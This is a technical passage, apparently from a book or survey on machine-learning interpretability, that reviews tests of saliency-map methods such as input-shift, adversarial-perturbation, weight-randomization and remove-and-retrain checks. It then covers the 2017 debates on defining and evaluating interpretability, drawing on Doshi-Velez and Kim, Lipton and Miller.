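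Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Suppose a user wants to tell models whose output rises with a feature from models whose output falls. If the user's rule is right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, it is right at most 20% of the time for some falling model. Guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time would do equally well.

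An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows the idea behind the proof. The functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces every such method to give the feature a score of 1 in both. But if the input rises to 1.1, the first function rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.88. The score measures the total change from the baseline, so the user can't infer from it how the output will respond to a further change in the input. With more features, linearity reduces the problem to this case.

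The plain gradient gets both cases right, with slopes of 1 and −1. Although it fails in the saturation example, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can reliably tell whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature, while methods that are both complete and linear can't.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it may not apply to trained networks, which aren't arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues responded to this objection with a calculation and experiments. The calculation showed that, for a simple family of curves, the sign of the score was wrong at least a quarter of the time. For the experiments, they trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range to find the right answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better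 on some tabular data sets, such as the one on credit approval, but every method performed close to chance on images.

The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually read a heat map by region. The results for tables are more worrying, because people do act on the scores for individual features. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They also list uses in intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemistry. Such scores were still in use in 2026, when *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offered a checklist for reporting them.

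A user who can state the question precisely often doesn't need a saliency method. In the example with two curves, running the model at 1.1 would have settled the question. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any sizeable response to a feature must extend over a range of values, so enough random trials will find it. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases where changing the pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so random trials won't work for a whole photograph.

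Two perturbation methods from 2017 search more efficiently through possible changes to a photograph. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi used optimization to find a region that changes the network's answer when blurred. Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal trained a second network to propose such regions in a single pass. Both methods test the network's response directly, but on altered images. The network may therefore respond to a blurred photograph simply because its training data included none like it, which is the same concern that led Sundararajan and colleagues to axioms.

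## Saliency methods put to controlled tests

The axioms gave no way to check whether a particular saliency map described its network accurately. A researcher would have to understand how the network reached its decision to know which pixels mattered, and would then have no need for the map. From October 2017, several groups avoided this problem by changing something whose effect they knew in advance, such as the encoding of the images or the network's weights, and checking whether the map changed as it should.

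### Adding a constant to every image

One program may store a picture with black as 0 and white as 1, and another may store the same picture with black as −1 and white as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argued that a difference like this shouldn't affect a saliency method's explanation if it doesn't affect the network. They called this requirement input invariance.

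To test it, they built two networks that make identical decisions. A unit in the first layer of the original network computes $w^T x + b_1$. Adding the same vector $m$ to every image changes this total by $w^T m$, and a new bias cancels the change:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m, \qquad w^T(x + m) + b_2 = w^T x + b_1$$

Every later layer then receives the same values as before, so the two networks produce the same output for every image. They also have the same weights and gradients.

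For example, suppose a unit has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and a bias of 0.5. For the input $(1, 0)$ it outputs 2.5. If both inputs are shifted by −1 and the bias is raised to 1.5 to compensate, the input becomes $(0, -1)$ and the output is still 2.5. The gradient is $(2, -1)$ in both cases. But gradient times input changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, which moves all the importance from the first input to the second even though the output is the same.

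Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network of three layers of 1,024 units each. It classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. They shifted every pixel by −1 and compared the maps from the two networks:

| Method | Same map from both networks |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | No |
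| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

Whether SmoothGrad passed depended on whether the method it averaged passed. PatternAttribution, which several of the same researchers had developed, compensates for the shift because it uses the covariance of the data.

The choice of baseline explains the two results for Integrated Gradients. Zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a black image in one network and a white image in the other. In the example with two inputs, a baseline of the darkest value would be $(0, 0)$ before the shift and $(-1, -1)$ after it. The input differs from the baseline by $(1, 0)$ both times, so both sets of scores are $(2, 0)$.

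The darkest value works only if the shift is the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkered box instead, Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines. They then worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat. If $\hat{s}$ is the map they wanted and $\nabla f$ is the gradient for a particular digit, the shift is

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the shifted image $x + m$ then gives exactly $\hat{s}$. To get the map $(0, 5)$ in the example above, the shift would be $(-1, -5)$, and with the matching bias the output would again be 2.5. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients all showed a cat as part of the explanation for a digit.

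The cat experiment is artificial, since every image the second network receives contains the same faint drawing, which the network's biases cancel out. Adding the drawing to the baseline as well would restore the original Integrated Gradients map, because the gradients and the differences from the baseline would be unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues also pointed out that normalizing the data beforehand would have protected many of the methods from this particular shift. The experiment therefore shows how much the map depends on a baseline that the user has to choose, not that Integrated Gradients miscalculates anything. The team also demonstrated this dependence on ordinary photographs, where two baselines gave visibly different maps. Anyone would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but a badly chosen baseline for audio or text could easily go unnoticed.

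Passing this test is, by itself, weak evidence that a saliency method is reliable, because a method that returned the same picture for every image and every network would also pass. The gradient and guided backpropagation pass because the two networks have identical weights.

### Changing one image slightly

A month earlier, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had left the network alone and altered single images. They looked for a small change $\delta$ that would alter the map as much as possible while the network kept its label:

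$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x), I(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here $I$ is the map and $D$ measures the difference between two maps. One version of the attack lowered the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third shifted importance towards a region the attacker chose. In one example, the network still identified a trailer truck correctly, but the map now showed a cloud above the truck as the most important part of the photograph.

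Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. All three methods were vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. Even random noise, which brightened or darkened each pixel by 8 levels, left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. This figure overstates the visible change, because importance that moves to a neighbouring pixel counts as lost. The overall shape of the maps stayed much the same under random noise but changed under the deliberate attacks.

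A tiny change to the input can overturn a saliency map. If a score equals the larger of two inputs, its gradient is $(1, 0)$ for inputs of 0.51 and 0.50 but $(0, 1)$ for inputs of 0.50 and 0.51, even though the score is 0.51 both times. A deep network contains many such switches. For smoother functions, a small input change $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ records how each gradient entry responds to each pixel. Small changes to many pixels add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found for changes that alter the label. Ghorbani and colleagues found smaller images harder to attack, which fits this account.

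Some researchers blamed the network for the instability of the saliency maps. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that sensitivity really does differ between the two. Evidence from *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) supports this view, since networks trained to resist adversarial examples also had clearer maps, in which the structure of the photograph was recognizable.

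But the choice of method also affects how stable the map is. In the example where the output is the larger of two inputs, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns all 0.51 to the larger input, so the whole attribution moves when the other input becomes larger. Shapley values change only from 0.26 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.26. They are stable because they also count what each input would contribute without the other. An unstable map is a problem for a doctor who uses it to decide where to take a biopsy, whether or not the network causes the instability.

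### Randomizing the network

Julius Adebayo and Been Kim had both worked on the constant-shift paper, which kept the network's decisions the same and checked whether the saliency map also stayed the same. In October 2018, they and four colleagues tried the reverse in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether the map changed, because a map that doesn't change can't help anyone find out what the network has learned.

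They ran three versions of the test:

- Cascading randomization replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the input. After each step, the researcher compares the new map with the original.
- Layer-by-layer randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were. This shows which layers a map depends on.
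- The permuted-label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorize the wrong labels, which it did for more than 95% of the training images, while on new images it did no better than guessing. The researcher compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used four measures of similarity between two maps. The first two are rank correlations, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of edges. The gradient's maps scored very close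 to zero on all four measures when compared with random noise.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. In the permuted-label test, the guided backpropagation map changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The most worrying example is a network that estimates a child's age from X-rays of bones. Its guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same after the researchers replaced all of its weights with random numbers, so a radiologist couldn't have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

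Grad-CAM's pass depends on the other evidence, because on ImageNet the method's SSIM scores were close to those of the two methods that failed. Later researchers studied how to measure similarity between maps.

### Why maps can look right without depending on the network

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output still closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the label "bird", so people are inclined to accept it.

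Some of this resemblance comes from the way a convolutional network works, even one with a single filter. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values of 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1. A filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and adds 1, which gives 1, 1, −3, 1 and 1. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, and the network's score is the sum of the results. Each pixel away from the ends of the row is added in one output and subtracted in the next. In the flat areas these two effects cancel, so the gradient is 0. At the edge, ReLU has zeroed one of the outputs, so the gradient is 1 on the last bright pixel and −1 on the first dark one, and the map shows the edge even though the filter has learned nothing.

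In a deep network with random weights, the plain gradient loses the structure of the input image, but guided backpropagation keeps it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the difference in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, a few months before the sanity checks appeared. In a random network, the filters that respond to a patch of an image are those whose weights happen to resemble it. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals during the backward pass, so it adds these filters with positive coefficients only, and their sum looks like the patch. The plain gradient adds them with positive and negative coefficients about equally often, which produces noise.

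Nie and colleagues proved that, in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the image itself, whatever the category. For small colour filters, about 1,000 are enough. The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, for which they relied more on experiments. In one, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map of a tabby cat for several randomly chosen categories.

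### Integrated Gradients and the missing signs

Adebayo and colleagues got mixed results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. After randomizing several blocks of layers, they could still make out a bird in both methods' maps of it. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

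This happens because both methods multiply a gradient by the image or by its difference from a baseline, and randomizing the network changes the gradient but not the image. For example, an image might have two black pixels, one bright pixel of 0.9 and one dim pixel of 0.1. In the trained network, the gradients for the bright and dim pixels might be 2 and 3, which gives scores of 0, 0, 1.8 and 0.3. In the random network they might be −1 and 2, which gives 0, 0, −0.9 and 0.2. If the signs are ignored, the two maps rank the pixels identically, so their rank correlation is 1, compared with −0.33 when the signs are kept.

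Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to an early version of the work, which four of the same researchers had presented at a workshop. In *A Note About*, their response to the workshop paper, they traced the apparent lack of change to two choices in the analysis: dropping the signs and counting black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST digit and get a score of zero from any network when the baseline is black. If two otherwise random maps share zeros at just half of their pixels, their rank correlation is already above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the same digit by two random gradients would produce. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0.

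Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper hadn't shown the method to be untrustworthy. The October paper reports the correlation both with and without signs, so little disagreement remains about the numbers. The signed scores distinguish a trained network from a random one, but a heat map that shows only their size, which is what people often look at, may not. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that researchers needed to find better ways to display the scores.

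### Disputes over the randomization test

A correct saliency map may also change little when a network's weights are randomized. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network can respond to nothing else, so the correct maps for the trained and random networks may be much alike. Many ImageNet photographs pose a similar problem because they show a single object in the centre.

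They therefore designed tasks where they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the part that mattered, and the maps differed from those of a random network.

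This is good evidence that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the network, although Yona and Greenfeld showed only a few examples and judged them by eye. The radiologist still couldn't have used the X-ray map to tell the trained network from the random one, even if the two maps were similar for a legitimate reason, perhaps because both networks responded to the bones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with the test. The first is that it favors noisy maps. Two unrelated noisy maps have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an almost perfect score. The plain gradient is noisy in deep networks, which improves its score for a reason unrelated to its quality.

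The other problem is that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever weights they have. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that when one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, and the stronger group contributes positively, the chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more is about 3% or less. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, randomizing a single layer may barely alter the category scores, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

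Binder and colleagues compared these results with those from a second test, in which they blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, nearly the reverse of the randomization test's ranking. They concluded that randomization can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. Five of the six researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on that.

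The blurring test has its own bias toward edge-like maps. Blurring removes the fine detail that these maps highlight, so even an edge detector might do fairly well. Guided backpropagation could therefore find regions that matter to the network while depending very little on the network's weights.

Two of the same researchers then helped to revise the randomization test. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed one version that averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. This raised the similarity scores of the gradient-based methods and slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods, from 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another.

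Their other version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the importance scores into bins and calculates the entropy, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The result is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing every layer:

$$q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

If the shares in four bins go from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.25 each, the entropy rises 47%, from 0.94 to 1.39. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, perhaps partly because a map that is noisy to begin with has less room to become more complex. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods passed a simple test of whether the map depends on the weights. But all scored poorly in absolute terms, and in some settings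 a purely random map ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the changes by eye on 15 detections. All four combinations scored 7 points each on one network and 5 each on another. On the third, the two based on guided backpropagation scored 1 each and the two based on Integrated Gradients scored 5 each. The network with the highest scores has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation blocks nothing there and is the same as the plain gradient. It is therefore too broad to say that guided backpropagation fails in general, because the failure comes from how it treats ReLUs.

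### Removing pixels and retraining

The blurring test is open to Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that a network may react to altered photographs simply because they are unfamiliar. Sara Hooker, who had jointly led the constant-shift work, and her colleagues addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, called remove and retrain, or ROAR, works as follows:

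1. Rank the pixels of every image in the data set with a saliency method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of them with a constant value.
3. Train new networks on the altered images, five for each method and each share.
4. Measure how much less accurate they are than a network trained on the original images.

If accuracy drops sharply, the missing pixels contained information that the new networks couldn't get from the remaining pixels. If accuracy holds up, the result is harder to interpret, because the missing pixels may have been useless or the remaining ones may have contained the same information.

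Retraining takes a lot of compute, so later researchers often ran the benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a good result for Grad-CAM and a poor one for Integrated Gradients, despite the axioms it satisfies.

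The pixels that Integrated Gradients picks out may still be useful. Its maps are scattered, and neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a new network can often infer the missing pixels from those that remain. Grad-CAM marks a whole patch, so removing it leaves no neighbours inside the patch to work from. The 2021 paper tested this idea by smoothing its own method's maps, which brought their results close to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related benchmark, ROAD.

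The more basic limitation is that the retrained network isn't the one the map was meant to explain. If a faithful map marks the snow behind a husky, a new network trained without the snow can learn to recognize the dog instead. Its accuracy may then hardly fall, which gives the faithful map a bad score. ROAR measures how much information the marked pixels contain about the labels, not how much a particular network relied on them.

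### What a pass or a failure establishes

The main results for five methods don't agree from one test to the next:

| Method | Constant shift | Randomized weights, 2018 | Blurring regions | ROAR on small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Pass | Weaker | Not in these papers |
| Gradient times input | Fail | Pass only with signs | Weaker | Not in these papers |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on baseline | Pass only with signs | Weaker | Poor |
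| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Fail | Stronger | Poor |
| Grad-CAM | Not in these papers | Pass | Not in these papers | Good |

The tests measure different things, which helps explain the disagreement. A map that fails the constant-shift test depends on how someone encoded the image or chose the baseline. If a map fails the randomization test and the network's behaviour really did change, nobody should use the map to look for faults in what that network has learned. It may still mark pixels that matter, just as a map that always marked the centre of the photograph often would.

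Passing the randomization test establishes much less than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A pass means that the map depends on the weights in some way, not that it shows the right pixels, and noise can pass too. People still overinterpret passes. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that a new image classifier's maps changed under cascading randomization and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which the test can't establish.

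The result also depends on how the layers are randomized. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports rank correlations for one pair of pictures, a bee and a fly. The correlation with the original map never rose above 0.30 when the researchers randomized the layers cumulatively, from either end of the network, but it reached 0.92 for one layer when they randomized one layer at a time. A faithful map should barely change if that layer has little influence on the network's output, so the correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how much the output changed.

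The choice of similarity measure can change whether a method passes the test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps from 28 images before and after randomizing all the weights. For its own method, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that the maps barely changed and the method failed, but the rank correlation was −0.163, which suggests that it passed. The areas each map ranked in the top tenth overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps can easily produce this combination. For example, the maps $(1.0, 1.1, 0.9)$ and $(1.1, 0.9, 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, because all their values are close to 1, but a rank correlation of −0.5. In the paper's comparison, Integrated Gradients was the only method whose maps changed clearly on every measure, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 and a rank correlation of 0.086.

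## The calls for rigor: definitions, evaluation and the December 2017 debates

Randomizing a network's weights can show that a saliency map does not depend on those weights, but a map that passes this test may still be useless. A radiologist may want the map to help catch the network's mistakes, while an engineer may want it to explain them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argued that researchers should test whether an explanation serves the use they claim for it. In December 2017, speakers at NIPS debated whether machine learning needed interpretability.

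### Judging by eye

Doshi-Velez and Kim began with properties people want from a system besides accuracy, such as safety and fairness. Nobody can list every test a partly self-driving car should pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory, so an algorithm can't simply optimize for these properties. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can at least check whether the reasoning is sound.

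Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers usually supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few features, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Both approaches rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They didn't dismiss this idea, since people are the right judges of what makes sense to people. But it doesn't help a researcher decide whether a model that uses five features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with five typical examples.

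In their tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked the audience to act out decision trees. These models reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and researchers often call them interpretable. The audience had to follow each tree for a given input and then raise a hand, clap or stomp. The first tree had three questions and the last had about twenty. The presenters then asked whether anyone could explain the overall logic of the last tree or say which feature mattered most. In their view, a person needs to understand enough of a model for the task at hand, but not every part of it, and decision trees may still suit a particular task.

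### When a system needs an explanation

Some systems need no explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the examples of sorting mail by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft. In such cases, either mistakes have no serious consequences or people have studied and used the system enough to trust it. The tutorial added that an explanation can help people game a system. For example, a borrower who learns that using a smaller share of their credit limit improves their credit score could try to get the limit raised. If they owe $2,000, raising the limit from $4,000 to $8,000 cuts the share used from 50% to 25%, although they are no better able to repay.

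Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations are needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much and take that into account. If one reading has a typical error of 10 metres, the average of 100 independent readings has an error of about 1 metre. More data doesn't help when the formal statement leaves out something people care about. If a hospital wants to know whom to treat first but trains a model to predict which patients will die, the model will still only predict deaths after training on another million records.

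They described five situations of this kind:

| Situation | What the formal problem leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | What would count as knowledge | Which features govern how galaxies form |
| Safety | A complete list of ways to fail | A self-driving car in city traffic |
| Ethics | A full definition of fairness, or a bias nobody foresaw | Loan approval |
| Mismatched objectives | The real goal behind a measurable substitute | A clinical system that controls cholesterol but ignores whether patients will follow the treatment |
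| Trade-offs between objectives | How much of one goal to give up for another | Privacy against accurate predictions |

This is a good account of why people ask for explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations will help. Someone still has to notice the problem in the explanation, and an unfaithful explanation may hide it. The tutorial slides include the blunt statement "Interpretability is not safety." Doshi-Velez and Kim called explanations only one way to make such gaps visible. They also expected the need for explanations to shrink as researchers formalized more goals, as had already happened for some kinds of privacy and fairness.

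### Three kinds of evaluation

Their paper sorts evaluations into three kinds by how closely they resemble the intended use. A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and produces a saliency map with each prediction can illustrate all three.

An **application-grounded** evaluation has the intended users do their real task, or part of it. Radiologists would diagnose patients with and without the maps, and researchers would count how many of the network's errors the radiologists caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a comparison with explanations made by people. If radiologists caught 12 of 20 errors unaided, 15 with the maps and 18 with a colleague's markings, the maps would help half as much as the markings. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

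A **human-grounded** evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do, so the network might sort everyday photographs instead of X-rays. Participants could choose the better of two maps, predict the network's answer from an image and its map, or say what would have to change in the image to get a different answer. These tasks measure different things. In the first, participants might choose a map from guided backpropagation because its outlines are crisp, even though it depends very little on the network's weights.

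Predicting the network's answer is a better test, but it needs careful design. If the network is right on 90 of 100 photographs, someone who recognizes every object will predict those 90 answers without looking at the maps, so only the ten mistakes can show whether the maps help. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore specified that participants should predict what the model will answer, whether or not it is correct.

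A **functionally-grounded** evaluation has no human participants. The researcher scores the explanation with a formula that stands in for quality, such as the share of the X-ray that holds 90% of the importance, on the assumption that doctors can check a small area more easily. This takes few resources, but a map that always marked the same small square would score very well. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such measures most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them, but also accepted them for methods at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical.

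Randomization tests don't fit easily into this scheme. They need no participants, but they measure only whether an explanation depends on the model, and an explanation must also be understandable to people. A map that outlined the lungs in every X-ray might help a radiologist look in the right place while revealing nothing about the network. An application-grounded test that counted only correct diagnoses would not detect this problem, which is a good reason to also count how many of the network's errors the radiologists catch.

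*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), the first version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, concluded that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims its method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or with people doing a closely related task. A paper that claims only to find a more accurate model within a class that people already understand can rely on a formula.

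### The matrix of tasks and methods

Testing every method in every application would be impractical, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to generalize from some applications to others. They imagined a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One entry might record how well a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helped doctors to identify pneumonia in patients under 30. An algorithm could then look for a few hidden factors that explain the whole matrix. If $P_{ij}$ is how well method $j$ works for task $i$, one such technique, matrix factorization, looks for short vectors such that

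$$P_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j$$

where $u_i$ describes what the task requires and $v_j$ describes what the method provides. With a single factor, every row is a multiple of every other row. If two methods score 0.4 and 0.6 on one task, and the first scores 0.6 on another task, the prediction for the second method there is 0.9. A hospital could use the prediction to decide which method to try first.

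They acknowledged that the proposal is expensive. A matrix of 20 tasks and 10 methods has 200 entries, and each requires a study in a real application. They suggested creating shared collections of problems, such as clinical cases in which the model has the patient's record but the clinician knows something more, and employing experts to do the assessments. The entries would also need a common scale, and it is hard to see how to compare the errors a doctor catches with the insight a biologist gains.

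Researchers could begin with cheaper experiments on the factors that seemed likely to matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested four factors for tasks: whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model, what the formal problem leaves out, how much time the user has, and how much the user knows. A nurse at a bedside and a scientist with a week to spare may need different explanations of the same model. For methods, the *Roadmap* version lists the units of the explanation (such as raw pixels or concepts like "chair"), the number of units, how they are organized and combined, and how the explanation expresses uncertainty.

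### Lipton's objection to the word

Eight months earlier, Lipton (2016) had similarly argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for explanations when the number a model optimizes doesn't capture what matters in use. But he doubted that "interpretability" was one thing. Researchers wanted it for at least five reasons: to trust a model, to find causes, to know whether it would work in new conditions, to inform a human decision and to check for fairness. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

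Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people produce afterwards without necessarily revealing the mechanism. Saliency maps and synthesized images belong to the post-hoc group. Transparency itself has three meanings in his account:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
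- **Algorithmic transparency:** researchers understand how the training procedure behaves, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions, too many to take in at once, but each case passes through only ten of them. A linear model has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can follow its calculation when it has thousands of engineered features. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks.

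Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. Lipton pointed out that the apparent effect of vaccination on flu risk may change sign depending on whether the model knows a patient's age. Invented figures for 200 people show how:

| Group | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Others | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
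| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Vaccinated people have less flu within each age group but more flu overall, because most of them are elderly. A model that omits age would give vaccination a positive weight, and a reader might conclude that the vaccine is harmful.

He was also wary of post-hoc explanations. He warned that moving a single pixel could produce a very different saliency map, over a year before Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated such instability. He was more worried that researchers trying to satisfy demands for explanations would end up with plausible but misleading ones. He noted that people also give such explanations, as when a university attributes a discriminatory admissions decision to "leadership".

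Lipton (2017) took the title of his December symposium paper, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, from a common argument for interpretability, that doctors won't accept a diagnosis without a reason. Few of the researchers who repeated this argument had asked doctors what they wanted. Some demands may be impossible to meet. No explanation of a standard classifier will satisfy people who insist that a program deciding on loans must understand what a loan is. Lipton also complained that authors sometimes offered an attractive visualization as the only proof that a model was interpretable.

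He also disagreed with critics who say that people can't explain their own decisions either. Every speaker at the conference, he wrote, could explain why they had submitted a paper and how that led to a trip to California. Such an explanation describes goals and events in the world, not the workings of a brain. Linear models are almost the reverse, since a person can read the formula but can't learn from it what in the world makes the model work.

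### Miller's case for social science

Tim Miller thought that computer scientists were ignoring decades of research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main conclusions from them:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
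- They expect one or two selected causes, not a complete list.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities.
- They explain things in conversation, taking account of what the listener already believes.

The first conclusion suggests a change to saliency maps. A map for "husky" usually shows what raised the husky score, but a user may want to know why the network didn't answer "wolf". To show that, a researcher could take the gradient of the husky score minus the wolf score. Suppose the gradient for a patch of fur is 3 for both animals, and for a patch of snow it is 1 for "husky" and −1 for "wolf". The ordinary husky map ranks the fur higher, but the difference map gives the fur 0 and the snow 2.

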